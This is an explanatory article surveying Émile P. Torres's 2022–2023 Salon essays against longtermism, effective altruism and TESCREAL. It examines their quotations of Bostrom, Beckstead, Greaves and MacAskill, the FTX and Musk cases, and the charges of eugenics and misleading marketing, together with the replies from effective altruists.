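# Salon's essays against longtermism, effective altruism and TESCREAL, and the replies to them

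## The essays, their author and their readers

Between April 2022 and July 2023 Salon, an American news and opinion website, published seven pieces by the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres attacking longtermism, the effective altruism movement and a wider family of ideas about technology and the human future. Longtermism is the view that making the far future go better is one of the most important moral tasks people face today. Torres thinks it is dangerous. Its defenders say Torres misdescribes it, and most of their longer replies address work Torres published elsewhere before the Salon pieces began.

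### The ideas under attack

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with money and careers. It took shape around 2010, mostly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members concentrated at first on global poverty, and many later turned to the far future. Three Oxford philosophers did much of the writing on it: Nick Bostrom, who founded the university's Future of Humanity Institute; Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020); and William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA whose *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought longtermism to a general audience.

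Some longtermists go further than the definition above and accept strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in choosing what to do now. They argue that if civilisation lasts for millions of years, or spreads beyond Earth, the people alive today are a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live. The largest figures in the debate are mostly counts of digital people, hypothetical conscious minds that run on computers. Bostrom has put the possible total at 10^58, a 1 followed by 58 zeros, compared with about 8 billion people now.

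Torres usually presents longtermism as resting on total utilitarianism, the moral theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. On this theory, adding happy lives makes the world better, just as making existing lives happier does. It would therefore give people a duty to bring about a large possible population, a duty that the possibility alone does not create. Longtermists maintain that they can argue for their view without this theory.

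An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Longtermists pay particular attention to the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many also hope that AGI will make a much better future possible.

The essays also discuss two related groups. Transhumanists hold that people should be free, or encouraged, to use technology to go beyond present human limits. The rationalist community centres on the website LessWrong and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and is concerned with better reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, grouped both with five other movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective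 altruism and longtermism.

### From advocate to critic

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", promoted longtermism for about a decade before turning against it. In Truthdig's *Go West, Weird Man*, they write that they "used to be a part of" the movement and recall being invited in 2017 to present their work at a two-month workshop in Sweden. They say they had not yet concluded that the movement's "eugenic fantasies" were "irredeemably flawed".

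In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) recounts that in 2019 a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in Cambridge, told them that effective altruism "is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed, but a few months later was "basically on board" with that view. Torres therefore knew the longtermist literature from the inside before writing the Salon essays, which helps to explain why the essays quote it so heavily.

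According to the Wikipedia article *Émile P. Torres*, Torres does not "wish to see or promote" human extinction, but argues that it would not be bad in itself if it happened without violence, for instance through falling birth rates. Their history of the subject, *Human Extinction*, came out in 2023.

According to Salon's author page, Torres had already written for the site about Donald Trump and about the writers known as New Atheists, among them Sam Harris and Steven Pinker. Their first long essay against longtermism, *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, appeared in the magazine Current Affairs in July 2021, with a subheading that accused "so-called rationalists" of creating "a disturbing secular religion". It opened with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, that climate change is "not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario".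 In October 2021 Aeon published a second long essay, in which Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Both essays first appeared under the name Phil Torres, which the older replies use.

### The seven Salon pieces

- 30 April 2022. Elon Musk had just agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, and in Salon's *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future* Torres argued that the purchase makes sense as longtermist philanthropy, meant for the people of the far future and largely indifferent to those now alive.
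- 17 July 2022. Musk had recently reposted a link to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", and in Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022) Torres, who here mentions having once been a "convert", argued that Musk follows Bostrom's version of longtermism and that no individual should have such power over humanity's future.
- 20 August 2022. As MacAskill's book appeared, Torres (2022), in *Understanding "longtermism"*, turned to the people behind the idea and argued that their opinions on subjects such as intelligence and population reveal how few people's interests it serves.
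- 10 September 2022. With MacAskill's publicity tour under way, Torres (2022), in *Selling "longtermism"*, argued that the movement softens its public message in order to win money and converts.
- 20 November 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed that month, and Torres (2022), in *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"*, argued that the ideology could excuse acts much worse than fraud.
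- 11 June 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, had released a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI on 30 May, and Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that some notable signatories care about what succeeds our species more than about the species itself.
- 29 July 2023. While technology executives were promising abundance through AGI, Salon (2023) ran Torres's interview with the futurist Monika Bielskyte, who argued that utopias almost always leave marginalised people out.

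The essays' target widens from one billionaire to a doctrine, then to a movement, and in the last two pieces to the whole TESCREAL bundle. The evidence changes much less. Bostrom's description of the worst catastrophes in history as "mere ripples" appears in the April, July and November pieces of 2022. A passage in which the philosopher Nick Beckstead compares the value of saving lives in rich and poor countries appears in April, August and November. Tallinn's remark about climate change, from the opening of the Current Affairs essay, also reappears in November. The essays therefore rely heavily on a few quotations, and misreading any one of them would affect several essays.

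Torres's definitions vary more. In the first Salon piece, published in April, an existential risk is any event that would keep humanity from "completely subjugating nature and maximizing economic productivity". By July it is, roughly, any event that would prevent people from maximising the total value in the universe. In August, Torres traces the April wording to Bostrom, who at one point defined the term by reference to "technological maturity", a state in which control over nature and economic productivity are close to their limits. Most people who work on existential risk mean something very different by the phrase, and a newcomer who first met it in Salon would get an odd idea of their aims. Torres treats "longtermism" itself more carefully in the November 2022 piece, which distinguishes a "moderate" version, defended by MacAskill in his book, from a "radical" one close to strong longtermism,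 and directs the gravest charges at the radical version.

The two essays on Musk rest on an inference about his motives. Musk wants to settle Mars, funds brain implants, worries about falling birth rates and has given millions of dollars to institutes that study existential risk. Torres argues that longtermism explains this combination better than any alternative, but grants that Musk plainly wants power too. Musk's repost of Bostrom's paper is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Torres concedes, a retweet need not be an endorsement. Stronger evidence came in August 2022, when Musk recommended MacAskill's book as "a close match for my philosophy".

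The Salon pieces infer that Musk acts on longtermism from his agreement with it, and the best challenge to that inference comes from Torres's own interviewee, Bielskyte, who told Torres that the two of them might differ here. She suspects that talk of a multiplanetary civilisation is mostly a "smokescreen" for personal enrichment. In the Salon interview she describes Tesla's share price as dependent on ever larger promises, and guesses that Musk's nearer goal is to mine the asteroid belt. Neither of them offers evidence that would decide between the two accounts, since either a believer or a salesman could have founded SpaceX. If Bielskyte is right, the claim that longtermism is already steering the richest man in the world fails, but the moral objections to longtermism still stand.

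Torres wrote all of these essays, except for Bielskyte's answers. Salon appears to have published no essays on longtermism, EA or TESCREAL by other writers, and none by Torres since July 2023, although Torres wrote for the site often enough that a later one may exist. The site has continued to cover Silicon Valley's promises. An item in Salon (2025) on Musk's forecast of near-total robotic labour makes a more familiar complaint, contrasting "utopian automation fantasies" with questions about inequality and control over work.

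### Readers and replies

Salon does not appear to publish readership figures for single articles, so the size of the audience is unknown. The August 2022 essay, *Understanding "longtermism"*, spread most widely at first. Curio, which records journalism as audio, released a 27-minute reading eleven days after publication. A translator put the whole text into Chinese, keeping many of the English phrases in brackets beside the translations. In September a blog on ethics and psychology reprinted the passage in which Torres defines longtermism as "a quasi-religious worldview, influenced by transhumanism and utilitarian ethics".

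The June 2023 essay reached readers whose politics were far from Torres's. Two days after it came out, Selwyn Duke drew on it at length in *The Tech Giants Whose GOAL Is Human Extinction*, an article for The New American, a conservative magazine with ties to the John Birch Society. Duke (2023) linked to a copy of the essay on MSN. He adopted Torres's account of TESCREAL and added the religious objection that people who do not believe in God have no objective standard by which to call their new world "better".

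MacAskill also noticed the criticism. Torres reports in a Salon essay that a 2022 NPR interview with MacAskill mentioned it, and that he spoke there of critics "attacking a straw man". Torres also notes in the essay that Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of EA, had cited Torres favourably. Singer's article dates from October 2021, however, so it is evidence of the reach of Torres's earlier writing.

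Claims about the essays' influence on scholarship and the wider press need the same caution. Scientific American has credited Gebru and Torres with naming the TESCREAL ideology, but they have used the term in many places besides Salon. Cuenca and Caro's 2024 journal article, *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower*, also connects Musk's conduct with futurist ideologies, and adds that these ideologies happen to suit his commercial interests. This resembles the argument of the first two Salon pieces, but the similarity does not show that the article drew on them. The essays' influence on academic work remains unproven.

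Effective altruists said little about the Salon essays when they appeared. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a user called Atsina linked to the August 2022 piece and asked what others thought. Atsina suspected "cherry-picked statements that are taken out of context" but wanted someone to put the criticisms in their strongest form. The thread reached a score of 8 and drew two comments, neither of which did so. One referred readers to longer replies that forum members had already written. The other said "the worst thing about it is that it's a Salon article" and complained of a lack of charity.

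Forum members had responded very differently to Torres's earlier writing. They went through it claim by claim, disputing its quotations and its account of what longtermists believe. One of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Torres had criticised by name. By August 2022 they may well have felt that they had already answered the case. Many of their answers still apply, since Salon repeated much of the 2021 evidence, but those answers predate what was new in 2022, such as the material on marketing and FTX. The writer Ozy Brennan replied separately to the TESCREAL idea in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk that addresses the concept as a whole and asks whether the label is informative.

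Torres now publishes mainly in their own Realtime Techpocalypse Newsletter, and has also written for Truthdig. Left-wing magazines interview them regularly, including Current Affairs in *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), Tribune in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Midlane, 2025), and Jacobin (2025). In the New Republic, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) takes up similar themes, arguing that the Silicon Valley elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. In November 2026, after Democratic gains in the US midterm elections, Torres announced in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) that they were founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute", as yet unnamed, and hoped to influence young progressives entering Congress.

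## The argument that longtermism neglects the living and could excuse harm

Torres makes essentially one moral argument in the Salon essays of April, July and November 2022, applying it first to Musk and then to Bankman-Fried. It has three premises, all of which Torres attributes to longtermists:

1. The future could hold an enormous number of people. Bostrom's figure is 10^58, while MacAskill and his fellow Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves give 10^45 for the Milky Way alone.
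2. Adding happy lives makes the world better, so it is a loss if a happy person never comes to exist.
3. People should choose the action with the greatest expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A tiny chance of helping a vast number of people can then beat the certainty of saving thousands.

In the November essay, Torres argues that people who reason this way will come to see present suffering as negligible, and that one of them may someday decide that an astronomically good future justifies an atrocity.

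The April essay in Salon illustrates the arithmetic with an action that benefits a minute percentage of 10^58 people. Torres writes the percentage as a decimal point, 44 zeros and a 1, and puts the result at 10 trillion people. This is 100 times too large, apparently because Torres overlooked the percentage sign. The figure is 10^-45 per cent, or 10^-47 as a fraction, which gives 100 billion people. The error doesn't undermine the argument, since 100 billion is still about twelve times the number of people now alive. A more serious weakness is that the example treats the 10^58 people as certain to exist.

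### "Astronomical Waste" and the question of speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives humanity loses by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes that it contains 10^13 stars and that each could power a planet-sized computer performing 10^42 operations per second. Together the computers would perform 10^55 operations per second. A human brain needs about 10^17, so they could run 10^38 minds at once. If each mind lives for about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 possible lives. That is about 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29. Counting only biological people, at 10 billion per star, he gets more than 10^13 per second.

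Bostrom argues that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict, though he acknowledges that these numbers seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would use up only 1 per cent of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

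In the July essay in Salon, Torres reports that Bostrom concludes that we should colonise space as soon as possible and, "even more important", reduce existential risk. Torres is right that Bostrom ranks reducing risk higher, but the essay presents rapid colonisation as his advice, when he raises that inference in order to correct it. Bostrom still sees some value in speed when safety is not at stake. Torres also calls space settlement the fifth priority, after the four that Bostrom assigns to existential risk, but Bostrom's paper has no fifth priority.

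Some utilitarians hold that we owe nothing to people who might never exist. Bostrom argues that they should give speed more weight if they think people now alive might live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, because some of those people will die with every year of delay. His case for haste in this paper therefore rests mainly on concern for the living.

### The people who might exist

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote a long reply to the essays that Torres published in Current Affairs and Aeon in 2021, focusing on the Aeon essay.

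Balwit answers that longtermists need not believe in digital people or space travel, because extinction would also prevent ordinary lives on Earth. Without those assumptions, the possible future population is far smaller but still huge. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good*, cites an estimate of 625 quadrillion people who could ever be born, or about 78 million for each person alive today. Greaves and MacAskill, according to *Paper summary*, a digest of their case for strong longtermism, consider 10^24 the lowest reasonable estimate of the expected future population. Leaving out digital people makes the view less strange, but a ratio of 78 million to one is still enough for the interests of future people to outweigh those of the living, so Balwit's reply does little to answer the charge of neglect.

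The second premise is more controversial. In a reply to Balwit, Torres compared a man who hides a bomb that will kill a million people in a thousand years with a woman whose invention will prevent a million births at that time. If only total happiness matters, and the lost happiness is the same, the two acts are equally bad. Torres thinks this is absurd. Karnofsky, a prominent EA funder, finds the question hard and has argued both sides of it.

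Balwit replies that longtermists need not be utilitarians of any kind. Greaves defends a similar claim for strong longtermism in 80,000 Hours' *Hilary Greaves on Pascal's mugging, strong longtermism*. She argues that even people who see no value in adding lives could do a great deal for whoever does live in the future, for instance by influencing how advanced AI develops. This is a good answer to the charge that longtermism is utilitarianism under another name. It also gives more people a reason to rank the far future first, which is what worries Torres.

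Longtermists themselves have doubts about the third premise. Beckstead's doctoral dissertation (2013), one of the founding texts of strong longtermism, devotes two chapters to the premise's difficulties. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, a tiny chance of an infinitely good outcome outranks every ordinary good, a result philosophers call fanaticism. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew changes the decision rule to give more weight to the worst outcomes. He argues that the same concern for the long term could then favour an earlier extinction, because the future might contain immense suffering.

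Balwit's colleagues often reply that the probabilities are not tiny. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If he is even roughly right, the case for reducing the risk does not depend on Torres's figure with 44 zeros.

### The quotations and their originals

Torres supports the charge of neglect mainly with quotations. The passage that has caused the most offence is Beckstead's comparison of lives in rich and poor countries. In April, Torres quoted him as writing that rich countries are more innovative and have more productive workers and that, "[Consequently,]" saving a life in a rich country now seems to him "substantially more important". The bracketed word replaces a sentence saying that, by ordinary humanitarian standards, lives in the two places are about equally important to save. A highlighted line in the same essay goes further, attributing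 the view to "leading longtermists" and omitting both "seems more plausible to me" and "other things being equal". The November essay restores the missing sentence.

In context, Beckstead is comparing indirect effects on later generations, and does not suggest that anyone's life is worth less in itself. He says at the outset that he is discussing only good and bad consequences, leaving aside justice and special obligations, and that he does not have "great confidence" in his thesis. His claim also assumes that other things are equal, but saving a life costs much less in a poor country. Balwit points out that Beckstead was giving part of his graduate student income to global poverty charities while he wrote the dissertation. Still, the difference in cost does not remove the ranking, and Beckstead does not rule out that the indirect effects could be large enough to outweigh that difference.

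The same page contains better evidence for Torres's argument than the disputed lines. Just before those lines, Beckstead writes that he now considers reducing suffering on factory farms "much less important" than he used to, relative to other things, because it does little to shape the far future. As Torres predicts, a longtermist has come to give present suffering lower priority.

The remark about "mere ripples" comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, where he explains that people acquired their instincts about danger from disasters humanity survived, so those instincts are a poor guide to disasters it would not survive. The April essay drops his opening words, "Tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected", and the later essays restore them, though the sentence is cold even in full. The missing context matters more for a related phrase, "a giant massacre for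 man, a small misstep for mankind". Bostrom wrote it about a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could recover, and he added in the next sentence that perhaps we should regard both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres leaves this out, and in July applies the phrase to the war in Ukraine.

Torres's April and November essays both accurately quote Bostrom's line about not wasting altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy", but the examples of such projects are not Bostrom's. In April, Torres follows the quotation with a list that includes world hunger, racism and women's equality, and the highlighted version reads as if longtermists had named them. In November, Torres credits Peter Singer with the reading that Bostrom means aid to the poor and the reduction of animal suffering. That reading is reasonable, since Bostrom's next sentence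 recommends concentrating on existential safety if it does far more good than the alternatives.

Torres says that the November essay quotes Greaves "in full", although the quotation contains two ellipses. It probably comes from Pummer's (2020) video interview, *Hilary Greaves talks longtermism*. Greaves says that there is "a clear case" for transferring resources to the global poor, but that reducing the risk of extinction would be "better still". Torres takes this to mean that "we shouldn't spend money on global poverty". Greaves is comparing two good uses of money, and does not call poverty unimportant. But a donor with a fixed budget who accepts her comparison would in practice spend nothing on global poverty, as Torres says.

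Balwit also accused Torres of cutting the words "for standard utilitarians" from Bostrom's sentence about humanity's top four priorities. The Aeon essay did cut them, but the July and November essays in Salon include them.

### Whether the living lose out

Longtermists often answer the charge of neglect by pointing out that extinction would kill everyone now alive. If $1 billion could lower the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would save an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive, at $1,250 each. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2021 that saving a life with malaria nets cost about $5,000. The comparison depends on the assumed reduction in risk, and nobody knows how much $1 billion would reduce it.

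This reply supports only the moderate form of longtermism. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if we count only the lives of present people, and none of them will live to enjoy a settled galaxy, existential risk is "a very important but not completely dominating concern", comparable to poverty and disease. To argue that it is overwhelmingly more important, a strong longtermist must also count future people, and Torres's objection then applies again.

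Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, offer strong longtermists a more limited position. They argue that the standard arguments establish only that a few neglected risks deserve more money now. They leave open whether the far future should govern nearly every decision, even after society has spent heavily on those risks. A government that accepted the minimal version could consistently fund both pandemic defences and hospitals. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a later longtermist paper, adds values, institutions and the distribution of power to the list of priorities, but also because of their lasting effects.

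EA's spending is more mixed than the quotations suggest. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated that in 2019 about 44 per cent of EA funding went to global health, 13 per cent to farm animals, and 10 per cent each to AI risk and biosecurity. Balwit put all longtermist spending at roughly $200 million a year around 2021. Funding for AI safety has grown since then, so Todd's estimate is a poor guide to the current split. But GiveWell alone directed nearly $400 million in 2024, mostly to health programmes in poor countries. The movement has clearly not abandoned the poor, but this does not refute Torres's claim about radical longtermism, because many of the people who pay for malaria nets are not radical longtermists.

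### The lunatic in Germany

To show how the reasoning could excuse harm, Torres borrows an example from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician. The head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is. A president who takes Bostrom's figures literally may conclude that it is worth killing everyone in Germany, because one millionth of 10^58 lives is 10^52, far more than Germany's population of about 84 million.

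The president's calculation leaves out the chance that a nuclear attack on Germany could start a wider war and raise the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. It also relies on the CIA's figure, which is a guess. EA writers have made both points in reply to the Aeon essay. These points show that the attack would probably be a mistake, but the lives of 84 million people would still depend on the accuracy of a forecast, and most people want a firmer guarantee.

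Strong longtermists can accept moral limits on harming others. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill separate a claim about which outcomes are best from a claim about what people ought to do. They do not assume consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, and their argument about what people ought to do covers only choices that break no serious moral constraint, which excludes destroying Germany. A longtermist who is also a strict utilitarian has no such limits, and Torres notes that about 70 per cent of the EA community leans towards utilitarianism. Torres also cites Bostrom's statement that pre-emptive violence should remain available as a "last-resort" option. Many governments hold the same view of ordinary threats, but when the stakes are this large, it is easier to believe that the last resort has become necessary.

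Häggström objects to how Torres has used his work. In an EA Forum comment on the Current Affairs essay (*All of Olle Häggström's Comments + Replies*), he wrote that Torres had repeatedly given "the misleading impression" that Häggström shared an anti-longtermist view, and that he had complained about it in 2020 without success. He devised the example as a warning about how not to apply longtermism. Salon's November essay, published after this complaint, corrects that impression by introducing him as "generally sympathetic with longtermism", although Torres still treats the example as a consequence of the ideology.

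Singer's words fit Torres's purpose better. In the 2021 article that Torres quotes, Singer warned that treating extinction as humanity's overriding concern can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" and justify almost anything that improves our odds of survival. He compared this with how Lenin and Stalin used Marx, but added that he did not suspect any present longtermist of condoning atrocities, a disclaimer Torres includes. Singer does not appear to have objected to the quotation. He opposes giving extinction absolute priority, but he does not oppose work on preventing it. In 2013 he and Beckstead helped write an essay arguing that the worst thing about human extinction would be the absence of future generations.

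### Musk as a test case

In the July essay, Torres bases the argument on similarities between Musk's aims and Bostrom's. Musk's hurry to settle space is a poor match for Bostrom's views, since Bostrom puts safety far above speed in his paper. Musk's fear of superintelligent machines fits better, although in 2023 he founded xAI, which builds the kind of system he had warned about.

Musk's spending is harder to reconcile with the theory. His gift to the Future of Humanity Institute was about $1.5 million. The $44 billion he paid for Twitter would have covered all longtermist spending, at Balwit's rate, for 220 years. Someone trying to maximise existential safety would have had much more obvious ways to spend the money. In 2025 Musk helped dismantle the US Agency for International Development, whose work included detecting outbreaks of disease abroad, a cause longtermists support. This is consistent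 with indifference to the living poor, but it does not look like concern for humanity's survival.

Torres has kept to the theory. In a November 2025 interview, Jacobin introduced Musk's sense of a cosmic mission as the product of "a concrete ideology" that he shares with other technology magnates. The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff explain Musk differently in their book *Muskism*. According to The New Republic, they think he could be the basis of a new economic order, much as Fordism grew out of Henry Ford's factories. Musk has endorsed longtermist ideas and may well find them flattering, but the evidence that they determine what he does is weak.

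### FTX

Bankman-Fried is a stronger case because he said much more about his reasons. Torres wrote in November 2022, before any trial, that longtermism "may have led him to believe that a little fraud" was acceptable. Earlier that year, Bankman-Fried had told the New Yorker that he had never been interested in helping the global poor and was committed to the long term. His FTX Future Fund, whose team included Beckstead and MacAskill, paid for longtermist projects.

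In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence. Caroline Ellison, who had run his trading firm, Alameda Research, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted into that framework. She also recalled him saying that he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if winning it made the world more than twice as good. These views are Torres's third premise in an extreme form, without any limit on risk or on harming others.

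In messages to a Vox reporter shortly after the collapse, Bankman-Fried agreed that his talk of ethics had been largely, though not entirely, a front. The sentencing judge, Lewis Kaplan, concluded that he had known his conduct was criminal and had made a bad bet on not getting caught. That conclusion doesn't settle whether his ethics were sincere, since a sincere utilitarian could have made the same bet as an ordinary fraudster.

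Within days of the collapse, MacAskill said that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed the movement's principles. He pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future* that warn against doing harm for the sake of good consequences. In 2024 he argued that the fraud did not look like the result of a careful calculation, and cited research on white-collar criminals, who often give little thought to what they are doing.

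Ellison's evidence makes it plausible that Bankman-Fried's moral views weakened his resistance to fraud. It links the fraud more to utilitarianism and an appetite for risk than to concern for the far future. A utilitarian who cared only about malaria could have reasoned the same way. Longtermism may have raised the stakes in his eyes, but her account does not show that it did. Balwit had argued that longtermists were unusually careful not to cause harm, and that their organisations published warnings against causing harm even for a good cause. The case weakens that reply, because those warnings were in print before FTX failed and the movement's largest new donor ignored them.

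## The charges of eugenics, marketing and silencing critics

Torres's August and September 2022 essays make three charges against longtermists themselves. The August essay, in Salon (2022), links them to eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children or what traits the children have. The September essay adds charges of misleading marketing and silencing critics.

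### Eugenics

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning a decline in inherited ability, among possible "crunches", in which humanity survives but never develops far beyond its present state. He suggests that an advanced society may need enough "intellectually talented individuals". He adds that such people seem to have fewer children in some places, so over a very long period humans might become "less brainy but more fertile".

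Bostrom then gives reasons not to worry. IQ scores rose dramatically over the past century, although it is not settled whether the abilities that matter improved. Genetic engineering may soon let parents choose genes associated with intelligence and health. In any case, natural evolution is so slow that other developments will make the issue "moot" first. He ends his discussion of crunches by judging them much less likely than bangs and advising readers not to let them "play a dominant role in our thinking".

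In the July Salon essay, Torres quotes the opening of this passage, leaves out the rising scores, resumes at the sentence on genetic engineering and stops before the conclusion. Torres then tells readers that, on this view, we should worry about the less intelligent outbreeding the smartest "just as much" as about nuclear war and runaway climate change, both of which Bostrom classes as bangs. Bostrom concluded nearly the opposite. The August essay repeats the charge without quoting the passage and also omits his reasons for setting the problem aside. Bostrom did, however, think the idea worth listing, and he offered the selection of children's genes as one answer to it.

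The July essay extends the charge to Musk because he tweeted that richer people have fewer children. The tweet does not mention intelligence, and Torres concedes that Musk has not used phrases such as "less desirable people".

The August essay also cites *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014), which considers parents who use in vitro fertilisation, have the embryos' genomes read, and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points on average, compared with picking one at random. Torres quotes a much larger figure, up to 130 points, which comes from a technique that an EA Forum reference page calls iterated embryo selection. Scientists would make eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryo, use them to create ten more embryos, and repeat this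 ten times.

Torres correctly reports the 130 points as an upper limit. But according to the paper's abstract, embryo selection alone will have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years, and the very large changes depend on stem-cell methods that nobody had yet applied to humans. Companies now sell the simpler, single-round version. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that these companies need to test their genetic predictors within families, because a predictor that works well across a population can work less well between siblings.

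Torres also uses historical evidence, calling transhumanism "the child of eugenics". Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The history is accurate, but most people condemn eugenics for its coercion. California sterilised some 20,000 people between 1909 and the 1970s, according to Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*. Neither the July nor the August essay cites a longtermist who wants the state to decide who may have children. One EA Forum post, *The effective altruist case for using genetic enhancement*, accepts the name "new eugenics" and defends the practice as voluntary. It also argues that people who want to ban the technology are the ones proposing coercion.

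Critics answer that eugenics was never only coercive, since eugenicists also encouraged people they considered superior to have more children. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Hipster Eugenics* responds to an advocate who asked people not to call her transhumanism eugenics. It points out that Huxley and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, both early transhumanists, were eugenicists. It also cites the historian Yuval Harari's prediction that the rich will become almost divine while the poor "die out in droves". Harari's point is more serious because it concerns what enhancement might do, not who first thought of it. If only rich parents can afford to select embryos, their free choices could still divide society into biological classes.

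Before the Salon essays appeared, a longtermist had answered similar criticism in the EA Forum post *Noticing the skulls longtermism edition*. The post calls the claim that transhumanism is the same as eugenics "farcical", but concedes that it is worrying for futurists to neglect their movement's roots.

In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres recounts finding a 1996 email that Bostrom had sent to the mailing list of the Extropians, an early transhumanist group. In it, Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself, with an apology dated 9 January 2023. According to The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email*, he had heard that someone was searching the archive and wanted to "get ahead" of them.

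In the apology, Bostrom called it "deeply unfair" that unequal schooling, nutrition and healthcare produce unequal outcomes, the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported. He left it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups. He also said that he did not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". Some academics found that qualification evasive.

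The College Fix reported that Oxford condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation. In August 2023 the investigators told Bostrom that they did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, according to the extract that Bostrom (2023) added to the apology. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. EA members disagreed. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology*, a Black member of the EA Forum wrote that the episode had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, because he had not pretended to hold more acceptable views.

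Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* presented the email alongside the passage on "dysgenic pressures". Reading them together is reasonable because Bostrom wrote them only six years apart, and the email gives readers grounds to distrust his interest in inherited intelligence. But the 2002 passage does not mention race, and the email does not change the passage's conclusion.

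The word "eugenics" fits what Shulman and Bostrom studied, and what some transhumanists support, if it covers any deliberate selection of children's traits. Torres has not shown that it fits if it implies compulsion. In either sense, it describes transhumanism better than longtermism. MacAskill's book mentions cloning scientists of Einstein's ability as one way to sustain research in a shrinking population, but a reader can reject that idea and still want to prevent pandemics for the sake of future generations.

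### Marketing

A 2019 EA Forum post by MacAskill, which Torres quotes, supports part of the marketing charge. In it, MacAskill compared two possible meanings of "longtermism". The weaker was an ethical view "particularly concerned with ensuring long-run outcomes go well". The stronger was that long-run outcomes are what we should be most concerned about. MacAskill thought the stronger view "probably right" and at first proposed giving it the name. He then chose the weaker one because he thought much of the public, including policymakers and business leaders, would find it attractive. If they came to see the long run as one important priority, he wrote, "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve".

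In the November Salon essay, Torres says the reason MacAskill's book defends the moderate version is "quite simply marketing". Public appeal clearly influenced his choice of definition, and readers of the book have good reason to want to know that he leans towards a more demanding view. But he explained the choice on a public forum, and he and Greaves defended strong longtermism in a paper that anyone could read. People can also hold the moderate view without accepting the stronger one.

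The book has very little about digital people, although they account for the figure of 10^45 in MacAskill's paper with Greaves. MacAskill told a Reddit user who asked about this that he had "really wanted to discuss this in the book" but had run out of space. Torres guesses that MacAskill was really afraid of sounding "too crazy-weird", the Reddit user's phrase. Lack of space is not a very convincing explanation, since MacAskill found room for cloned Einsteins and for digital workers who could replace human researchers. But Torres has no direct evidence for this guess, and MacAskill's reply did link to a paper on digital minds that Bostrom had co-written.

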